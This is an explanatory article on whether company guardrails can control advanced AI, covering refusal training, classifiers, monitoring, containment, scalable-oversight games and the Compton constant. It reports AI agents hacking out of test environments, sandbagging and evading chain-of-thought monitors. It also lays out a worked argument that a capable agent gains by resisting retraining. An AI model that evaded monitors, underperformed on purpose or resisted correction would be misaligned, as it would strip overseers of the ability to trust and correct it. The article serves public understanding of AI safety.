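# Can AI companies' guardrails control dangerous future AI? The arguments and the comparison with nuclear weapons

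## What company guardrails are and what is claimed about them

AI guardrails are measures that a company adds to an AI system to keep it from doing harm. Some work during training, some work around the finished model, and some limit who may use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, rely on guardrails whenever they release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. In 2026, a public dispute arose over whether such measures could also control far more powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, argued one side in an interview with the news agency AFP on 15 September, which The Straits Times published as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He said that humanity is "losing control" of AI. He called the technology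 an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons" and said the world must govern it through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards.

Bengio's statement makes one claim about the technology and another about government, and a reader can accept either without the other. He called the destruction of humanity an extreme case and thought the shutdown of a banking system serious enough. President Trump had dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes" the day before Bengio spoke to AFP. Bengio also has a stake in the matter. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a different and safer form of advanced AI, and Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars the day after the interview. He returned to the subject in November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

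### Five kinds of guardrail

Developers build a frontier model in two stages, which Bengio describes in a post on his site, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* The model first learns to imitate human writing by training on a large share of everything people have ever digitised. It then goes through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that adjusts the network step by step to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Part of this second stage is alignment training, which rewards the model for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict those raters would approve of.

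Training to refuse belongs to the second stage and acts on the model itself. It is measured by how well the refusals hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a forbidden answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

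Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI has added some that also check the activity inside the network. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 announcement of two models, says that the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's system can pass a request that triggers them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers it instead.

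Restricted access limits who can use a model. In September Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations. Anyone may use Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Because only the safeguards differ, a member of the public who uses Fable is using a system with the same underlying abilities as Mythos. When Anthropic first previewed models of this class, it made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, as Axios recalled in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

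Monitoring checks how an AI system behaves over time. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's monitoring classifiers check an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text the model generates while working towards an answer, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

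Containment limits what a system can reach. The simplest example is a test environment with no internet connection. After its agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to strengthen isolation and network controls.

### One request and one long task

Suppose someone asks Astra to find an unknown flaw in a well-protected server and write code that exploits it. The response depends first on the account. OpenAI keeps Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for approved users, at first a small group of testers, so one of them might get help that an ordinary customer would not. For accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests. Classifiers then screen the request. If it reaches the model, training should lead to a refusal, and if that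 fails, classifiers screen the answer. Afterwards, OpenAI searches past activity for signs of abuse and acts against the people behind it. Harm requires all of these safeguards to fail, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth.

Using two layers of guardrails stops more requests than using one, but a persistent attacker may still get through. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak set. If, for illustration, the classifiers missed one in ten of those and the two layers failed independently, 0.85% of the requests would get through (0.085 × 0.1). Someone who made 100 independent attempts would then have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0085)^100). Real layers may also fail together, because a disguise that gets past one can get past the next. The guardrails therefore depend heavily on the slower measures that look across conversations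 and can identify a persistent attacker before they have made that many attempts.

A guardrail can stop an agent even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Suppose a software company leaves an Astra agent to work on a faulty program overnight. The account is in order, the classifiers have nothing to block, and the model has nothing to refuse. Some hours in, an automatic reviewer rejects one of the agent's commands. OpenAI tested this situation. The agent passes if it ends the task or looks for a safer way to do it, and fails if it retries a similar command or bypasses the reviewer. Astra never bypassed the reviewer in these tests.

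If an agent did so in practice, monitoring would be the next layer. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before work continues. Where other software runs the model directly, the task stops. Containment is the only layer after monitoring. An agent cannot attack a system it cannot reach, but an agent without files, passwords or network access is of little use to the customer, who therefore grants much of this access in advance.

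OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss things. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that incriminating information appears there less often. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks too. These results come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed inside ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

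### Two jobs under one word

The term "guardrail" covers two kinds of protection. The request calls for protection against misuse, which is harm that people do using an AI system. The overnight task calls for protection against a system acting contrary to the intentions of the people who run it. In its account of Astra, OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from those against what it calls "unauthorized, misaligned actions". Alignment here means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so.

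Success in preventing misuse is little evidence that a company can stop a model from acting against its operator. The trained model is one of the guardrails against a malicious user, but in the overnight task it is what the guardrails have to control. Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its developer's own computers before it has any customers, and OpenAI accepts that this danger extends to internal development. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help if it misbehaves without receiving one. Preventing a model from acting against its operator doesn't prevent misuse either, since a perfectly obedient model would help any operator who wanted to make a weapon.

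Another reason comes from Bengio's account of training, in which alignment training rewards whatever raters are likely to approve of without specifying what that is. A model can win that approval by flattering raters, deceiving them or withholding information from them. A high refusal rate shows that training has worked on the kinds of requests testers thought to write, but not which other goals the model has learned from human writing or from rewards for completing tasks.

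Astra improved on both counts. Besides the jailbreak set, OpenAI ran a test with bait, in which a model given very hard hacking exercises could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same round of training can serve both purposes. OpenAI still needed a separate test for each, because nobody could have worked out the second result from the first.

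### Loss of control and superintelligence

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The second condition is harder to meet. If a company shuts down a misbehaving agent, alignment has failed but the company has kept control. Bengio told the World Economic Forum that people "could not just pull the plug" if AI systems used their cybersecurity skills to copy themselves to many computers.

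People could also lose control of AI gradually. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that people might hand over one office, university or ministry after another to machines and lose the ability to do the work themselves. No guardrail would register a breach, because an operator would have consented to every step.

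Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt its development, similarly defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", in a petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. No such system exists, but loss of control would not require one, because the AI in Bengio's example needs little beyond great skill at breaking into computers.

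According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that current systems show early signs of some capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but at levels too low to enable one. The report also described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". Bengio's words to AFP are consistent with that finding if by "losing" he meant a process under way, but not if he meant that control is already gone.

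Frontier agents in late 2026 have uneven abilities. OpenAI judges that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company has also released 722 manuscripts that claim solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. But *Data-centre slowdown*, the November 2026 Mint opinion column that gives those numbers, argues that most businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the capabilities available to them are still modest.

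### The positions and the disputes

Some people think guardrails will fail because companies cannot reliably align or control today's systems, and future ones will be smarter and harder to understand. Others think engineers can keep control if training, monitoring and containment improve as fast as the models do. A third group thinks the danger comes from what people and institutions do with a powerful but ordinary technology, not from runaway superintelligence.

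The companies' own claims are narrower than any of these, because each concerns one model at one time. OpenAI believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release under its own rules. Anthropic assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk", a judgement it repeated in its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5. People close to the companies are much less confident about what comes next. The Korea Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped to invent the method of training on human approval. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026),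 he argued that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes for cheating and deception by AI models.

Whether the nuclear comparison is sound is a separate dispute. Bengio compared AI and nuclear weapons as international challenges, which implies that no country can manage AI alone. He could hold that view without believing that a model resembles a bomb or that states could count and inspect AI systems as they do warheads. The comparison is also partly discouraging because the first attempt at international control of atomic energy, the United States' Baruch Plan of 1946, failed.

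People disagree about who should set the limits. OpenAI wrote the framework it applied to Astra, and it also judged that the model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber danger and that its own safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a common standards body. Bengio wants restrictions that bind every firm. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, goes further and wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, distrusts the companies' requests for regulation. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* reports that he said such rules would slow down everyone behind the American leaders and let those leaders stay in first place.

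## The case that guardrails will fail against much more capable AI

People who expect guardrails to fail can accept that they do some good on today's models, because their argument is about systems far more capable than the people and programs supervising them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped create modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about that prospect. In an interview that Fortune reported, he described the possibility that AI systems will "get much smarter than us and then just take control away from us". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

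ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, takes this argument to legislators. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, cites the repeated warnings of Hinton and Bengio in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He writes that leading AI scientists say there is "no technical means in sight" for controlling AI more intelligent than people.

The argument is that training cannot guarantee what a system aims at, and that a capable system with the wrong aims has reason to resist correction. Its overseers may be too weak to notice or stop it, and if it succeeds, people may not get another chance. The conclusion depends on most of these steps, because a system with good aims does little harm even if oversight is weak, and strong oversight might contain a system with bad aims.

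### Training rewards behaviour and leaves the goal open

Alignment training rewards what raters approve of, but nobody writes a goal into the network, and nobody can yet reliably identify the finished model's goal. If developers trained an AI programmer this way, the goal of writing programs that work would earn the same rewards as the goal of writing programs that raters believe work. Both goals produce the same behaviour while raters can tell whether a program works. The behaviour diverges when programs are too long or too strange for raters to check, and a superintelligence would write many such programs. A trained guardrail is also a learned tendency, so good behaviour on work that people can check does not show which goal the model has.

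Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them survive. But selection did not make people want as many descendants as possible. People now satisfy their taste for sugar with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy, which an observer of early humans could hardly have predicted. By the same reasoning, developers cannot predict what a model's learned preferences will lead to once the model has many more options.

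Stating the goal explicitly would not obviously help. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) retells an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence told to maximise happiness might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because developers can inspect a model, notice a problem and retrain it, which natural selection could not do. They also start from human writing, which describes honesty and kindness in great detail, so a model does not have to discover these from rewards alone. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's bait test fits this more hopeful view, but it could also mean that Astra has learned to recognise tests. The argument from training therefore justifies uncertainty about a model's goals, but it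 does not establish the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### Why a capable system might resist correction

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some means of reaching them. If people switch a system off, it cannot pursue its goal, whatever that goal is, and if they retrain it, it may stop pursuing that goal. More money, computers and access help with almost any goal. A system could therefore be dangerous without hostility towards people or a special wish to survive.

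People who hold this view expect the problem to appear late, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it continues as it is, and a 10% chance if its developers retrain it. Suppose also that resisting retraining works with probability *s*, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent no chance of achieving its goal. Resisting gives it a chance of 0.9 × *s* and accepting retraining gives it 0.1, so resisting is the better choice once *s* is above about 11%. Until the agent was capable enough to pass that threshold, it would cooperate and look the same from the outside as an agent that sincerely wanted correction. If that is right, the good conduct of today's models is poor evidence about much stronger ones.

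Incentives face the same difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might doubt that people would deliver the rewards meant to control it. Developers have taken the possibility of resistance seriously enough to include it in their rules. According to *The Problem*, an online essay on the dangers of superintelligence, Anthropic associated one of its danger levels with AI "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down".

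The calculation assumes an agent that has a lasting goal, compares possible futures and gives no weight to obeying people. A model that finishes a task and stops may have little reason to protect its own future. Developers could also try to train a model to be willing to accept correction, but they would have to know that the training had worked, which is the difficulty described above.

An AI with a motive to resist may also lack the ability to win. In the discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that a single AI agent would have to outdo the vast majority of other agents, human and AI, to gain control of the world. The participant thought this extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists. The reply was that even unspecialised AI systems might surpass the most capable human specialists, given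 enough time. The point about specialists is strong if the AI has many rivals of similar ability, but weaker if it has a long lead. It also assumes that other AI agents would not side with the one seeking control.

### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. The United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year, according to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). Such standards are based on decades of crashes, near misses and broken components. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and people could not begin to compile one if the first serious failure left them unable to correct the system. Engels and colleagues write that "we may only get one chance" to control or align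 the first superhuman systems.

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, takes this argument to its limit in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence almost overnight. He argues that safeguards that only probably work are unacceptable because such a system would exploit any gap. When Hunt put this point to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike answered that the real world has no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough". Leike is right about engineering in general, but his answer doesn't explain how anyone would learn in time that a safeguard was not good enough.

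Hunt's version of the argument depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improves gradually over many generations, guardrails should fail in smaller ways first. Companies can learn from a serious failure, as OpenAI did when it tightened its network controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But a system that cooperates until it can resist successfully would give no small warnings that it will resist, and a warning helps only if the company has time to act on it before training the next model.

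### When the overseer is weaker

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so companies use AI models to supervise other AI models. The difficulty comes when the supervised model is the more capable of the two. Chess players have a standard way to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning, the Elo rating. For the weaker side, the expected chance is:

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

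With no gap, the chance is 50%. The weaker side's chance falls to about 24% at a gap of 200 points, 1/11 (about 9%) at 400, and about 1% at 800.

Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to oversight. They had language models compete in four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to evade it. They rated each model separately in the two roles.

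| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden killer through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side after two AI debaters have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play about a fictional company | 9.4% |

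The 51.7% result for Debate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. It looks like an exception because a random player almost never wins the other games.

These percentages are estimates from fitted lines, not direct observations at a 400-point gap. Engels and colleagues plotted each model's rating as Guard or Houdini against its general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers. They assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The 400-point gap is in general ability and can produce a larger or smaller rating gap in a particular game, which is why the table does not just repeat the 9% from the formula.

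The Guards did better in the actual matches than the table suggests. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The low estimate comes from the fitted line for Houdinis being steeper than the one for Guards. But stronger models gained mainly by producing working backdoors more often, and were no better than weaker models at hiding the ones that worked. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the Guards but did little for the Houdinis.

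Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of oversight, which many researchers hope will extend control to superintelligence. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Overseeing the final system in a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, the sides are evenly matched at each step, so both Guards win 25% of the time. Four steps give the highest success rate, about 33%. With eight steps the rate falls to 27%, because each added step is another chance to fail. If the Guard has no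 such advantage, splitting oversight into steps lowers the success rate. For example, with a total gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed about 6% of the time.

The best prospect for oversight is therefore to choose tasks that favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues model skill at a task as rising with general ability only between a lower and an upper plateau. At the upper plateau, more intelligence no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A developer who could confine a powerful system to such tasks would not need an equally powerful supervisor. Real overseers can also use measures that the study's games leave out, such as restricting what the supervised system can access.

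The experiments may also be too optimistic. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and a system trained to deceive might do it better. The backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, whereas real attacks can spread across many files. Debate assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced agents might cooperate to mislead the judge. Wargames, by contrast, may overstate the danger, because a model that describes a good escape in a role-play may be unable to carry one out.

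### The Compton constant

The "Compton constant" is the MIT group's name for the probability that superintelligence will escape human control. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it before building such a system, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "They have to calculate the percentage." The article attributes to him an estimate of 90% but doesn't explain how he reached it.

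The main text of the paper does not give the 90% figure. It reports that Hinton and Alan Turing thought loss of control was the default outcome of superintelligence, that Amodei put the probability at 10–20%, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered it negligible. The 90% figure is close to the failure rates implied by the estimates for Backdoor Code and Wargames, so it may come from similar calculations. Treating it as a forecast requires assuming that those games resemble real oversight, that 400 points is the right gap, that the links in a chain fail independently, and that defeat for the overseer means permanent loss of control. Debate would give 48% under the same assumptions. Engels and colleagues say their method would estimate the risk when applied to more realistic settings.

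Other methods produce very different numbers. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared advanced AI with earlier cases such as the rise of human intelligence and the growth of corporations. His estimates varied widely depending on which cases he used and how he used them. The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, and the probability that AI gains control over humanity's current resources ranged from 5% to 60%. Tegmark was estimating a different outcome from either of these.

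Even a small, constant risk adds up if companies take it repeatedly. If each new system carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control after *n* systems is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance falls to one half after about 69 systems, which would take a little under six years at one system a month.

The name comes from the American physicist Arthur Compton and a worry about the first atomic bomb. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an account by Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took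 the question to Compton, his superior. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did more detailed calculations.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. The report remained secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. The physicists compared the energy fusion would add to the heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater, the reaction dies out. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's lowest ratio of losses to gains, about 1.6. Reaching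 such temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration. The report still ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

None of this produced a probability. The famous number first appeared in 1959, in a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article as saying that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Later versions differ. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, ten times as much, while Horgan gives one in three million, about a ninth as much. Bethe rejected all such figures. He wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities;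 it is simply impossible", and he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Teller was less absolute. In a letter of October 1945, he said he thought the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

The history is a better precedent for a standard of proof than for a percentage estimate of risk. The physicists knew the main processes that would feed or cool the reaction and could put limits on each. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes an AI system keep or lose a goal, or of how much capability it needs to defeat its overseers. Browne draws this contrast in his case for prohibition, arguing that the bomb's designers calculated that disaster was extraordinarily unlikely, whereas many leading AI scientists say they have no means of control. If a company published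 a Compton constant today, the figure would mostly reflect the company's assumptions, but publishing it could still be useful because outsiders could then challenge those assumptions.

### What mathematics rules out

If nobody can be sure of a system's goals or oversee it reliably, a company might contain the system and let it act only after checking that its actions will be harmless. In a 2021 journal paper, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no such check can be perfect. Their argument builds on a 1936 result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can solve it for every program and every input.

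The proof supposes that someone has written a perfect harm checker, a program that always finishes and always determines correctly whether another program will harm people. Now take any program T with an input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. When T stops, it carries out an action that harms people.

If T stops, the new program does harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches its second step and harms nobody. Running the harm checker on the new program would therefore show whether T stops, since the answer would be "harmful" if it does and "harmless" if it doesn't. This works for every T and I, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

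The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but not a cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program harmless. For example, a company could run only programs that provably finish within a million steps and never send anything outside a sealed computer. This checker would reject many harmless programs, including some very useful ones, but it would never approve a harmful one if its proofs and its assumptions about the world were correct. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by definition, because they require a successful control strategy to allow every harmless program.

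The same proof also applies to the programs on a phone, which nobody can check with complete generality either. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use phones with confidence anyway, and ask whether this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence.

One of their own examples shows how much people can still learn about particular programs. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 researchers still could not settle which program with five internal states was the busy beaver, because they had been unable to analyze about 40 of those programs. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024.

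Alfonseca and colleagues also have a more practical reply to the cautious policy. Engineers do prove programs safe in restricted settings such as train scheduling. But a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need a full programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and existing proof techniques cannot handle that combination. Better techniques might overturn this argument, which rests on what a useful superintelligence would need and what can be proved today. At present, nobody can prove that a frontier model will never cause harm, so a company that ran only provably safe systems could not run one. Companies run these models without such proof, and the dispute is over how much assurance short of proof would be acceptable for a superintelligence.

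*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) indicates that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a model cannot be guaranteed to block all harmful content.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, draws on arguments like these to make a general claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. As Hunt summarises it, he reasons that people can't understand how present systems work or predict what they will do, and that both tasks become harder as the systems grow more capable. The weak point is the word "fully", because control doesn't usually require perfect prediction. Passengers have good grounds to trust airlines even though they can't explain or predict everything a pilot does. Yampolskiy accepts that imperfect solutions may be better than nothing. He told Hunt that efforts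 to find them might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, and neither offered a calculation.

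## The case that engineers can keep advanced AI under control

People who think advanced AI can stay under control want to treat it the way engineers treat aircraft and reactors. Engineers rarely have proof that a machine will never cause harm. They gather enough evidence to use it under stated conditions, and reassess when the machine or the conditions change. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that they can strengthen the safeguards on their current kind of model as it becomes more capable. Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, think controllable AI is possible but needs a different design.

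### Safeguards that rise with capability

Anthropic published the first company rules of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under these rules, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and if a model has one, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. Because the requirement depends on test results, nobody has to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive.

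OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

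OpenAI applied the Critical rule to Astra after deciding on 7 August 2026 that the model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Many research jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to better-protected systems.

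The thresholds leave out some of the abilities that matter most for loss of control. In 2025 OpenAI used "research categories", for which it was still developing tests, to cover a model's ability to copy itself without human help, underperform on purpose and undermine safeguards. A model could therefore get better at evading its overseers without crossing a threshold that required stronger safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

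Anthropic's rules used to be stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, still matches safeguards to capabilities, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets out its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses the remaining danger in Risk Reports. In April it also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request outside review of those reports.

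The companies do not claim that safeguards can keep up with any level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded human understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before a model crossed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits.

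Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system.

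### A written case before training continues

Thresholds determine when a company needs safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Other dangerous industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer that has only failed to find a danger has not yet made such an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

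Suppose a company claims that a training run will not interfere with anyone else's computers. It might argue that the model has no route to the internet, and cite tests in which skilled attackers failed to find one. It might also argue that staff would stop the run in time if the model did get out, and cite the results of drills. A reviewer can then challenge each part. For example, the attackers may have been less skilled than the model will be at the end of the run. This is a particular problem for AI, because training changes the system that the safety case describes.

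In September 2026 OpenAI said that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge in ways that make aviation's level of rigour hard to reach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical measures:

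- Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment.
- They would track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which the run could not go ahead.
- Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that loses marks for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions.
- Security teams would attack the test environment using versions of the model from the run itself, which partly answers the objection about weak attackers.
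- Live monitoring would alert a person on call and pause the run if necessary, and developers would keep records that nobody could alter.

Several senior leaders would review the document, and each could veto the run. Yang Liang (2026) adds in DoNews' *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

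OpenAI has put part of this into effect. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, although OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of them would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He was uneasy about their reliance on listing risks, which can cover only the risks somebody has thought of. He also wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would be useful because a company that records only successful attempts misses its earliest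 warnings.

### How much protection the layers add

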